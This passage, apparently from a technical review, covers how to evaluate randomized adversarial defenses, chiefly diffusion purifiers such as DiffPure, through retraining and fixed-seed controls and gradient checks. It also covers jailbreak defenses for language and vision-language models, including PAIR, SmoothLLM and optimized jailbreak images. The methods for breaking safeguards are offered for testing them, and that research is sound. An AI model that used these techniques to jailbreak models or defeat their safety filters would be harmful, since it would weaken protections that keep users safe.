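A company that blocks accounts after one harmful request might choose the single copy, because the vote lowers the one-try rate by only seven percentage points and more than doubles the wait. The vote makes more sense for a company that can't block anyone, but that company should still expect a persistent attacker to succeed on 18% of requests within ten tries, and on a larger share if it allows more tries.

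## Checking whether the randomness itself protects

A randomized defense can do well under a tuned attack and fair scoring even if its randomness adds no protection. The model may already make so many mistakes on preprocessed inputs that an attack can cause fewer new ones, or the deterministic part of the preprocessing may provide all the protection. Testers can check for this with two control experiments. In one, they retrain the model on preprocessed data and attack it again. In the other, they fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values, so that the defense makes the same random choices every time and the attacker can know them.

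### Retraining on preprocessed data

Heavy preprocessing lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so defenders usually fine-tune the model on preprocessed examples. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue that this step undoes the defense, because a model that classifies preprocessed inputs accurately has learned to ignore the preprocessing. They call a model invariant if it gives $t(x)$ the same label as $x$ for every transformation $t$ and every input $x$. Attacking a fully invariant model is the same problem with or without the defense.

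Gao and colleagues work this out for a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number. Half the inputs have the label −1 and half have +1, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 centered on its label. The attacker may move an input by up to $\epsilon$. The defense adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. The classifier goes through four stages:

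- **Undefended.** It answers with the sign of $x$, which is the best possible rule here.
- **Defended.** It answers with the sign of $x+\theta$. Because $\theta$ averages 1, the data have shifted and the decision boundary is in the wrong place.
- **Retrained.** It answers with the sign of $x+\theta-1$, which corrects the shift but not the noise.
- **Voted.** It takes a majority vote of the retrained classifier over many draws. The noise cancels out, and the answer is the sign of $x$ again.

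With $\Phi$ as the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $s=\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, the share of all inputs that are correct under attack is $\Phi(1-\epsilon)$ for the undefended and voted classifiers and $\Phi((1-\epsilon)/s)$ for the retrained one. For the defended one it is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\big(-\epsilon/s\big)+\Phi\big((2-\epsilon)/s\big)\Big].$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the accuracy without an attack. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the results are:

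| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs | Correct under attack, of those correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Defended | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Voted | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The defense helps on the measure in the last column, but retraining removes that benefit. It hurts on the measure in the middle column, where retraining reverses some of the harm.

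Counting inputs shows why. Out of 1,000 inputs, the undefended classifier gets 841 right and the attacker flips 150 of them, while the defended classifier gets 711 right and the attacker flips 102. But the defense itself misclassifies 130 more inputs before any attack, so the total number of wrong answers after the attack is 391 instead of 309. Most of the extra errors are on inputs labeled −1, because the defense moves the center of that group onto the decision boundary. Inputs near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and the defense mislabels many of them before the attacker can flip them, so they drop out of the denominator.

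### The theorem and its assumptions

Gao and colleagues prove that the pattern in the last column holds throughout retraining. They measure invariance as the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers agree,

$$R(k)=\Pr[\mathrm{sgn}(x+\theta-k)=\mathrm{sgn}(x)],$$

where $k$ is the boundary, which retraining moves from 0 toward 1. As $k$ approaches 1, and again when voting starts, invariance and ordinary accuracy strictly rise, while robust accuracy among initially correct inputs strictly falls. The proof assumes that the defense only adds $\theta$, that retraining can only move the boundary, and that voting starts after retraining and uses many votes. It also sets $\sigma^2=1$ and $\epsilon=1$.

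At $\epsilon=1$, the share of all inputs that are correct under attack is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\big(\tfrac{k-1}{\sqrt2}\big)+\Phi\big(\tfrac{1-k}{\sqrt2}\big)\Big]=\tfrac12$$

for every $k$, because the two terms always add up to 1. Exactly half of all inputs survive at each of the four stages. Robust accuracy still goes from 59% to 70%, 66% and back to 59%, and the whole movement comes from the denominator. This fits the interpretation of Gao and colleagues that the apparent robustness is a product of the errors the defense introduces.

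However, the defense gives a real gain in the model at $\epsilon=1.5$, where the shares of all inputs that survive are 31%, 39%, 36% and 31%. The attacker beats the undefended classifier most of the time at this $\epsilon$, and random errors sometimes turn a wrong answer back into the right one. A tester should report results with both denominators, next to the accuracy without an attack.

### Real classifiers before and after fine-tuning

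Gao and colleagues ran the same comparison on Imagenette with a network that labeled 96.9% of clean images correctly. The defense applied up to six of BaRT's transformations, including noise, blurring and swirling, and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. The attack used 200 steps of PGD with one random draw per step and a budget of 8/255. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images for 30 epochs raised its accuracy on clean images with the defense on to more than 90%, but the attack success rate also rose, to nearly 100%.

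The choice of denominator can't explain this result. If a network labels more than 90% of images correctly and an attacker makes it mislabel nearly all of those, its accuracy under attack is close to zero, whether measured over all images or only over those it labeled correctly before the attack.

They also tested Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost never succeeded against the original network, but the same attacks did far better against the fine-tuned network. The defense lost much, but not all, of its effect. Low success against the original network doesn't prove that successful attack images were rare, since a one-draw attack is weak against strong noise. The comparison still shows that a defender can't combine the original network's robustness with the fine-tuned network's accuracy.

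### How far the toy model carries over

The argument about full invariance applies to a model of any size, but to be useful, a large model only has to give the same answers on ordinary inputs. A good purifier would preserve those answers and change the answers to attacked inputs, which Gao and colleagues name as one way future defenses could avoid the trade-off. Their toy classifier can't do this because its only adjustable part is one threshold.

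The toy model also leaves out a way randomness could help. With one-dimensional inputs, the attacker's best move is always toward the boundary, whatever the value of $\theta$. An image can change in thousands of directions, and the best one may depend on the random draw. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the randomness in a diffusion purifier protects anything, which the fixed-seed control tests more directly.

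### Fixing the seed

Lucas and colleagues built deterministic versions of three randomized defenses and ran PGD against both versions on CIFAR-10. A deterministic version adds the same noise to every input, and the attacker knows that noise.

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. Its two versions became equally robust at about five copies, far fewer than the usual 100, so the robustness came from combining several predictions rather than from unpredictability. The second defense adds noise and then nudges the image toward a higher score from an energy-based model, which rates how plausible an image is. Its two versions were almost equally robust even with a single noisy copy.

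Lucas and colleagues also tested versions of DiffPure that cycle through a few seeds. Accuracy under attack was 67% with one seed and 83% with two, and three seeds were enough to match the 88% reached with fully random noise. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning.

But the attack behind these figures, a version of PGD from the AutoAttack package, was weak against DiffPure. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 89% accuracy for DiffPure with no attack, so an attack that leaves 88% has barely lowered it. Their own attack, with 20 steps and ten draws per step, lowered accuracy to 56%.

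Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although the standard version draws more noise while it cleans the image. Liu and colleagues tested a similar purifier and found that it kept 47% accuracy with fresh noise, 45% when the attacker knew only the initial noise, 35% when the attacker knew only the later noise, and 17% when the attacker knew both. A tester who fixes only one source of randomness could therefore wrongly conclude that randomness hardly matters.

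Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar drop. The table gives accuracy under attack in all three studies:

| Test | Fresh noise | Fixed noise, known to attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 17% |
| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 24% |
| Liu and Wei, ImageNet | 59% | 30% |

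The stronger attacks reverse the conclusion for diffusion purifiers, which lose most of their measured robustness when the randomness is removed. They still do better than the undefended classifier, which had 0% accuracy under attack in Liu and colleagues' tests. Liu and Wei attribute the remaining robustness to compression. With the noise fixed, the purifier shrinks a small cluster of altered images to about a quarter of its radius, which weakens the attacker's changes before they reach the classifier.

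Smoothing probably reacts differently from purification because it takes a vote over many random draws, so no single draw matters much. A purifier usually gives the classifier one cleaned image, and the classifier's answer depends heavily on the noise used for that image.

### Whether the difference counts as protection

Breaking the fixed-seed version doesn't refute a claim of white-box robustness, because that claim assumes the attacker doesn't know the random values drawn. Liu and Wei nonetheless treat the gap between the fixed-seed and randomized versions as gradient masking, while Liu and colleagues argue that it is real protection.

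An inequality makes the disagreement precise. For one image, let $c(x',t)$ be 1 if the classifier is right about the altered image $x'$ under draw $t$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat x$ be the image that the tester's attack found. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min_{x'} c(x',t)\big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\mathbb{E}_t\big[c(x',t)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[c(\hat x,t)\big].$$

The left side is the robust accuracy when the attacker knows each draw and makes a separate image for it. The middle is the true robust accuracy per run when the attacker must choose one image for all draws. The right side is the robust accuracy the tester measures. The gap between left and middle is the protection from randomness, and the gap between middle and right is due to the attack failing to find the best image. The fixed-seed control estimates the left side, but nobody can measure the middle directly.

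Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.08 between the best attack directions for two different seeds, and of 0.17 between an EOT attack's direction and the best direction for a given seed. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 possible sets of noise and had it step along the average gradient, which raised the loss much less than a step aimed at one known set. Both results suggest that it is hard to find a single image that works for most random draws. But the test with 128 sets used only one gradient step, and a longer search might find such an image.

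Some of the gap certainly came from the attack being too weak. When Liu and colleagues strengthened it from 20 steps with 10 draws to 200 steps with 20 draws, accuracy with fresh noise fell from 47% to 41%. That purifier's true accuracy under attack is therefore at most 41%, and these tests don't show how much lower it might be.

*Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that purifiers with more random sampling kept higher accuracy under attack, so it recommends more randomness. Accuracy under attack would also be higher if the extra randomness only made the attack less effective, without making the purifier more robust.

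Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness even in deployment, partly because an attacker can retry against a random defense. The later results make this poor advice for diffusion purifiers, which lose most of their measured robustness once an attacker learns the seed. Randomness also has uses that neither control measures. It hinders attackers who have few queries, as Gao and colleagues accept, and randomized smoothing needs fresh noise for its mathematical guarantee. Lucas and colleagues' deterministic version of smoothing did equally well under attack, but they acknowledge that it loses the guarantee.

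Their suggestion to publish a deterministic version for testing is still useful because it lets a tester check the attack by brute force. The tester picks up to six directions in which an image can change, tries a grid of points along them, and runs PGD restricted to the same directions. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On a network with discontinuous functions, PGD found 63% and the grid found 95%, which showed that the defense was making PGD miss attack images.

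### Running both controls on a jailbreak defense

Nobody appears to have published both controls for a jailbreak defense. Wang and colleagues came closest to the retraining control when they fine-tuned vision-language models on images with added Gaussian noise. Before fine-tuning, adding noise to an ordinary image raised MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic outputs from 34.8% to 44.1%. Afterward, noise barely changed the rate, which was 16.0% without it and 16.5% with it. But the training data also included 2,000 safety examples, so the results don't isolate the effect of the noise training.

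A cleaner version needs two fine-tuned copies of the model:

1. Train copy A on harmless examples that have gone through the preprocessor, and copy B on the same examples without preprocessing. Leave safety examples out of both. Copy B is necessary because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless.
2. Put the preprocessor in front of both copies. Check that A handles ordinary preprocessed requests better than B, and that both still refuse the harmful requests when there is no attack.
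3. Build a new attack against each copy with the same amount of computation, and compare success as a share of all the harmful requests.

If attacks succeed much more often against A, the defense worked partly because the model handles preprocessed inputs poorly. A model that can't understand garbled prompts won't give harmful answers to them, but it also won't give useful answers when ordinary prompts are garbled.

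For the fixed-seed control, the tester fixes the image noise or the character changes and turns off the model's random choice of words. They attack this version with the seed known, then repeat the attack with two, three and ten seeds, and finally with fresh draws. If the attack's success rate stays about the same throughout, the randomness adds little protection against this attack. If the rate drops as the number of seeds grows, the tester should give the attack more draws and steps before crediting the defense.

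A fixed seed also makes text attacks easier to run. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests its defense adaptively only with PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt to jailbreak another. The stated reason is that attacks needing gradients can't run through the defense. With the seed fixed, each candidate prompt always gets the same score, so a token-swapping search can rank candidates without gradients or repeated queries of the same prompt.

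*Breaking the Assumptions* tries to separate a defense's contribution from the refusals the model's safety training would produce anyway. It compares six defenses on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts collected from public sources. SmoothLLM's character changes raised the attack success rate in some cases. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, and changing the maximum number of deleted tokens made no difference. The attack was static, but varying the amount of preprocessing is still a quick check to run before either control. If a defense's strength setting has no effect on the results, the defense is probably not what is stopping the attacks.

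## Attacking diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers combine most of the difficulties described so far. DiffPure runs a large neural network about a hundred times in sequence to clean one small image, drawing new noise each time. An attacker needs gradients through the whole chain, averaged over many draws, and a tester has to decide how many runs to count. Published estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack range from about 10% to more than 80% on the same dataset with the same pixel budget. Most of the difference comes from how researchers computed the gradients and counted the runs.

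### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works in two stages:

1. The defender chooses a time $t^*$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the submitted image with Gaussian noise, giving the image the weight $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$ and the noise the weight $\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}$. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 at time 0 and close to 0 at time 1, when almost nothing but noise remains.
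2. The purifier goes back from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps. At each step, a network trained on clean images estimates how to make the noisy image more probable as a picture. The purifier moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. On CIFAR-10 the usual setting is $t^* = 0.1$ with steps of 0.001, which makes 100 steps.

The table shows the mixture at several values of $t^*$, for a common noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 0.06.

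| Time $t^*$ | Weight of the image | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

At $t^* = 0.03$, much of the attack may survive because the noise is less than twice as large as the attacker's biggest change to a pixel. At 0.3, the noise is stronger than what remains of the picture, and the purifier has to generate missing detail. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that as they raised $t^*$ from 0.03 to 0.3, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose until about 0.2 and then fell.

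The usual argument for DiffPure's robustness is that it projects an image back onto the set of natural pictures, the same idea that lay behind PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. If the denoiser were perfect, the probability of getting the cleaned image $\hat x$ from the submitted image $x$ would be

$$\Pr(\hat x \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat x)\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat x - x\|_2^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right),$$

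where $p(\hat x)$ is the probability of $\hat x$ as a natural picture. The second factor favors pictures close to the submitted one. The first makes it very unlikely that the purifier returns an image with an attack pattern still in it, because such images hardly ever occur naturally. A larger $t^*$ weakens the second factor, so the purifier may also return a natural picture of something else.

### Getting a gradient through a hundred steps

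Computing a gradient the ordinary way requires keeping the network's internal values from every denoising step in memory. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous path described by a differential equation and solves a second equation backward along that path. The memory needed stays constant however long the path is. The gradient is exact in theory, but a numerical solver makes small errors that distort it.

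Lee and Kim computed the attack on a coarser surrogate purifier, which removes the same total amount of noise in far fewer steps, so an ordinary gradient fits in memory. They then measured accuracy on those images with the full purifier. With PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% using the surrogate, 74.38% using the adjoint method, and 81.45% using BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing gradients. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack left 63.60% accuracy.

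These results removed DiffPure's apparent advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture kept 66% accuracy under PGD. Lee and Kim also found that putting a diffusion purifier in front of a larger adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under attack from 69% to 58%.

Checkpointing gives exact gradients with less memory. The attacker saves only the image after each denoising step. They then work backward from the last step, rerunning the steps one at a time from the saved images and multiplying each step's derivative into the gradient. Du, Hill and Cai found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) that this roughly doubles the computing time.

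### How the measured robustness fell

Several teams then attacked DiffPure with new methods. DiffAttack (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps to push the image off course early. DiffHammer concentrates on the random draws it classifies as vulnerable. Li, Sun and colleagues used checkpointing to compute full gradients in their 2024 paper on ADBM, their own purifier. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), they also found PGD with EOT more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers.

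Kassis and colleagues built DiffBreak, a toolkit for attacking these defenses with corrected gradients. The table combines their results, the earlier results they cite, and results from Lee and Kim and from Du and colleagues. All the tests use CIFAR-10. An asterisk marks a larger classifier.

| Test of DiffPure | Gradient | Draws per attack step | Runs that decide each image | Attacker's limits | Accuracy left |
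|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 10–20 | 1 | 8/255, one try | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | 20 | 1 | 8/255, one try | 46.84% |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | Adjoint, extra losses | 10–20 | 1 | 8/255, one try | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Full | 10 | Any of 20 | 8/255, retries | 56.25% |
| DiffHammer, 2024* | Surrogate, with an error | 10 | Any of 10, at every attack step | 8/255, retries | 22.66% |
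| DiffBreak | Full | 128 | 1 | 8/255, one try | 48.05% |
| DiffBreak | Full | 10 | Any of 20 | 8/255, retries | 30.86% |
| DiffBreak* | Full | 10 | Any of 10, at every attack step | 8/255, retries | 17.19% |
| DiffBreak* | Full | 10 | Vote of 10 | 8/255 | 39.45% |
| DiffBreak, low-frequency | Full | 128 | Vote of 128 | Perceptual limit, no pixel budget | 2.73% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Full | 20 | Average of 50 | 8/255 | 42.75% |

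(The range of 10 to 20 draws is what Kassis and colleagues give as typical of earlier work.)

When attacks are scored on a single run of the final image, the strongest ones since 2023 have all left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of about 44% to 48%. Better gradients brought it down from 71% to that range. The further fall to 17% comes largely from giving the attacker more tries, though gradients still matter there. When an attack succeeds if any of 20 runs fools the model, Liu and colleagues measured 56.25%, while corrected gradients left 30.86%.

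On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier to 24% using one run and 22% using the average of 50 runs. Nie and colleagues had reported 41%.

### Steering the denoiser

Kassis and colleagues dispute the projection argument's assumption that the denoiser accurately models natural pictures. They object that the denoiser is itself a trained network whose output an attacker can manipulate, because its input at every step depends on the submitted image. A small change that survives the noise can slightly shift the denoiser's first estimate. The next step starts from the shifted image, and over 100 steps the purifier may produce a clean-looking picture that the classifier mislabels.

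According to their theorem, an attack that uses gradients through the whole purifier optimizes the denoising process itself. The proof expresses the probability of a wrong label as an average over the random noise, then shows that the average gradient over many draws converges to the gradient of that probability. This is the same identity that justifies EOT, applied to a diffusion process.

The theorem treats the denoiser's parameters as if they changed with the input, but the real weights stay fixed and only the denoiser's inputs and outputs change. The proof therefore shows that the attacker is searching in a useful direction, but only the experiments can show how often the search will succeed.

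If correct gradients already steer the denoiser, the special features of DiffAttack and DiffHammer should add little. Kassis and colleagues tested this by rerunning both attacks with corrected gradients and a vote of ten. Accuracy was 39.45% under both the ordinary attack and DiffAttack, and 38.28% under DiffHammer, a difference of three images out of 256. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, DiffAttack did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving accuracy at 42% compared with 33%.

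### Five faults in earlier attacks

Kassis and colleagues traced much of the earlier robustness to problems in the attack code. The simplest problem was averaging over too few draws. When they computed the same average gradient 20 times, the results became more consistent as the number of draws increased, up to about 64. Earlier code often cleaned the copies one at a time, which made it too slow to use many draws. DiffBreak cleans up to 128 CIFAR-10 images in parallel and computes their average gradient in about 53 seconds. At that rate, 100 attack steps take about an hour and a half per image.

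A less obvious fault came from rounding. A popular software library stores the current time in one number format, while checkpointing code may use another. The two values drift apart, so the denoiser runs at slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. The resulting gradient error was small for very short purification runs, but it exceeded 90% of the correct gradient's size by $t^* = 0.03$ and was as large as the correct gradient at DiffPure's normal setting of 0.1.

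DiffHammer's code had a different mismatch. It ran the purifier forward in fine steps but computed the gradient as if the steps were twice as long. Correcting this reduced accuracy under DiffHammer from 22.66% to 10.16%, where the attack succeeded if any of ten runs at any attack step gave a misclassification.

Randomness can also differ between the forward and backward passes. This hardly matters for plain DiffPure, because the added noise drops out of the derivative, but it can matter for guided purifiers, whose steps may depend on the noise in more complicated ways. Even with the noise fixed, the graphics card's software may run different routines on the two passes. This caused a relative error of about 0.00007 until Kassis and colleagues forced it to use the same routines on both.

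The largest gradient errors came from leaving out guidance. A guided purifier such as GDMP repeatedly compares the image it is cleaning with the submitted one to preserve the content. The submitted image therefore affects the result at every step, and a gradient that follows only the main path misses these effects. For GDMP, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.

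MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance, so it depends entirely on this path. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues included guidance in the gradient and reduced accuracy to 2.73% when one misclassification in 128 runs counted as a successful attack, and to 25.78% under a majority vote.

Guidance can also bring the adversarial perturbation back into the cleaned image. Lee and Kim found that a purifier without guidance kept 38% accuracy under PGD with EOT. Adding guidance based on structural similarity raised accuracy on clean images from 88% to 94% but reduced accuracy under attack to 7%. Under BPDA, the two versions had performed almost equally.

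### What repeated runs and voting change

The 17.19% result comes from a severe version of worst-of-N scoring. The attack ran for up to 100 steps, and at each step Kassis and colleagues cleaned the current image ten times. The attack stopped and counted as a success at the first wrong label. Each image could therefore be cleaned and classified up to 1,000 times, although the attack kept changing it between steps.

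Counting an attack as a success once the defense fails on a single run fits an attacker who can keep submitting new versions to the real system. It overstates the success of an attacker who prepares an image on their own copy and submits it once, because the defender's next run may give the right label. Du and colleagues object to it for this reason. They saved the final images from a rerun of DiffAttack, purified each one 50 times and averaged the classifier's scores. DiffPure's accuracy was then 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% reported in the DiffAttack paper.

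The result also lacks a matched control. Kassis and colleagues measured 89% accuracy on clean images using one run per image. In DiffHammer's tests, accuracy on clean images fell to 77% when a single error in ten runs counted as a failure, so some of the drop from 89% to 17% comes from repeated runs alone.

A majority vote restored part of the robustness:

| Cleaned copies | Any copy fails | Majority vote fails |
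|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% left | 35.16% left |
| 10 | 17.19% left | 39.45% left |
| 128 | 17.58% left | 47.72% left |

The attacker used ten draws per step in the first two rows and 128 in the last. The vote of 128 did better even though the extra draws gave the attacker more precise gradients. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the randomness offers some protection against ordinary pixel attacks, because few images fool the classifier on most draws. This agrees with the fixed-seed tests of diffusion purifiers, in which much of the measured robustness disappeared once the attacker knew the noise.

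Du and colleagues' average over 50 runs was 42.75%, which is between the two voting results. Because separate teams got similar results, a figure of roughly 40% to 48% is more credible for a voting version of DiffPure at 8/255, at least against current attacks.

### Low-frequency changes and the pixel budget

Ordinary PGD can change each pixel independently of its neighbors, and the purifier's noise hides such fine patterns well. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that changes neighboring pixels together. It passes the image through a series of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The attack learns separate weights for every pixel, along with a direct change $\delta$ to the image. With $F$ as the series of filters, it minimizes

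$$\ell\big(F(x+\delta)\big) + c\cdot\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\,F(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\;0\big\}.$$

The first term falls as the purified image moves toward a wrong label. The second term uses LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing how a neural network responds to them. This term is zero if the difference is at most 0.05, and the attack discards any image that exceeds that limit.

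On CIFAR-10, this attack left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy under a vote of 128. On ImageNet, it left all three tested classifiers with 0% under a vote of eight. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure did no better, with 0.78% accuracy.

But these images don't have to stay within 8/255. Suppose a pixel with value 0.2 lies next to a bright area with value 0.8. A filter that gives the bright area 10% of the weight raises the pixel to 0.26. This small blur at an edge might be invisible, but it changes the pixel by about 15/255, nearly twice the 8/255 limit.

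The low-frequency attack therefore doesn't refute a claim limited to 8/255, for which the relevant result is the 38% to 48% that DiffPure kept under a vote in the pixel-limited tests. The attack does refute a broader claim that the purifier stops changes people wouldn't notice, provided that an LPIPS value of 0.05 is unnoticeable. Kassis and colleagues took that threshold from earlier work and did not test it on people. A tester could connect the two claims by adding a pixel limit to the low-frequency attack and reporting the results at 8/255, 16/255 and higher.

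### Purifiers that claim to resist

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) proposes a purifier that held up against this attack in the paper's own tests. The purifier adjusts the submitted image in up to 20 small steps. At each step, it makes a lightly noised and a heavily noised copy, denoises both, and moves the image toward a combination of the results. The heavily noised copy should contain less of the attack but also less of the image's detail than the lightly noised one. A variant, TARO-2-AA, adds a network trained to recognize attack patterns.

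| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255, approximate gradient | 512 | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 0.5, approximate gradient | 512 | 69.2% | 88.2% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255, full gradient | 128 | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 64 | Not tested | 90.1% |

The PGD and low-frequency attacks averaged over 20 draws. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0% under the same low-frequency attack, so the attack code worked against an ordinary purifier. Images that the low-frequency attack made for DiffPure also failed against TARO-2-AA, which kept 94.7%.

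The approximate gradient covers only one step of TARO's process, and TARO-2 lost 17 percentage points of accuracy when AutoAttack used the full gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas describe differentiating through the complete purifier only for that AutoAttack test, which used 128 images. TARO-2-AA's accuracy under the low-frequency attack stayed close to its clean accuracy of about 93%, which could mean that the defense removes low-frequency changes or that the attack had poor gradients.

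TARO-2 also kept more accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 than with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which looks odd. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 2/255, so most such changes should fit within the 8/255 budget. In the same tests, DiffPure kept 82% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 51% at 8/255. TARO-2's opposite result suggests that the attack at 8/255 missed adversarial images it could have found. A tester could start that attack from the successful ℓ2 images, with their changes clipped to 8/255.

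The defense's settings also changed between tests. TARO-2-AA used an adjustment step of 0.1 against PGD and 0.02 against the low-frequency attack, and the noise settings differed too. A deployed system has to use one configuration against every attacker. As of December 2026, no independent attack on TARO appears to be public, so its results are best treated as unconfirmed, although its first evaluation was better than usual.

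Other new purifiers still rely on tests that overstated DiffPure's accuracy. *AMRM-Pure* uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training, though it cites the finding that PGD with EOT is stronger. *NADD* (2026) uses adjoint gradients where it can't compute full ones. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests its purifier with BPDA and a fixed seed, and with an attack on the classifier alone. Compared with PGD and the surrogate in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, AutoAttack overstated accuracy by 17 percentage points, the adjoint method by 28 and BPDA by 35. The errors may differ for the new purifiers, but their published results don't rule out errors that large.

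### Checking the gradient

An attack that uses a wrong gradient usually finishes without an error message and produces a high robustness score. In TARO's appendix, Wesego and Rooshenas give an example from CLIPure, a defense that cleans an image by following the gradient of its own objective. An attacker has to differentiate through that inner gradient, but PyTorch treats it as a constant by default. When they restored the missing derivatives, CLIPure's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from the reported 91.1% to 0.0%.

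The following checks would catch most of the faults described here:

1. **Replay every step.** Save the noise and the intermediate images on the forward pass. When the code reruns a step to compute its derivative, compare the result with the saved image. Kassis and colleagues require an exact match at every step. This catches rounding drift, mismatched step sizes and noise that changes between passes.
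2. **Compare with an ordinary gradient.** Shorten the purifier until the standard method fits in memory, and compute the gradient both ways. Du and colleagues got agreement to within about one part in a million. Passing this check isn't enough, because the rounding error in older code became serious only on longer runs.
3. **Nudge the image at full length.** Fix all the noise, choose a random direction $v$ and a small $h$, and check that
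$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\approx v\cdot\nabla L(x).$$
Repeat this for several directions and values of $h$.
4. **Repeat the average.** Compute the EOT gradient twice with separate draws. If the two results point in very different directions, use more draws or smaller attack steps.
5. **Compare attacks.** Run BPDA and the surrogate with the same number of steps and draws. If either beats the supposedly exact gradient, look for a fault before reporting a result.

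The third check finds errors that the first can't. CLIPure's forward pass was correct, so replaying it would have produced matching images even though the gradient was missing a path. Nudging the image changes the loss through every path, including guidance. The noise has to stay fixed because the loss might differ by 1 between draws, while the nudge changes it by only 0.001.

The fourth check doesn't require perfect agreement. In the worst-of-N tests, 128 draws did no better than ten in a 100-step attack, probably because a long attack also averages its gradients across steps.

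The fifth check could have exposed the earlier problems. When an attack counted as successful if any of ten runs succeeded, BPDA reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 32.81% in Kassis and colleagues' test, while DiffHammer's supposedly full-gradient attack had reduced it only to 36.91%. The corrected full gradient reduced it to 17.19%.

Once the gradient has been checked, the tester still has to show that the attack ran long enough. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, extend their attacks from 60 to 180 steps to check that they have converged, and confirm that accuracy doesn't rise when the pixel budget grows. The tester then has to evaluate the final images on purifier runs that weren't used in the attack. In three trials by Du and colleagues on the same 60 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack ranged from 48% to 58% with one run per image, but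 only from 55% to 58% when averaged over 50 runs.

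## Testing image purification for vision-language models

The idea of purifying images for vision-language models dates to the first visual jailbreaks. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a single optimized image could make MiniGPT-4 comply with many kinds of harmful request. Compared with an ordinary photo, the image raised the share of harmful responses from 50% to 84% for requests about violence and crime, and from 49% to 91% for disinformation. The attack also worked on other models. Images made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from a related model, InstructBLIP, from 34.2% to 57.5%. Shortly afterward, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues separately reported jailbreaking aligned models with adversarial examples.

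Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure as a defense because it can serve as a preprocessing step for any model. Many later image defenses are variants of it. No published test of these purifiers appears to include a jailbreak image that the attacker optimized through the purifier, so the tests mostly measure protection against attackers who don't know about the purifier.

### What the DiffPure-VLM results show

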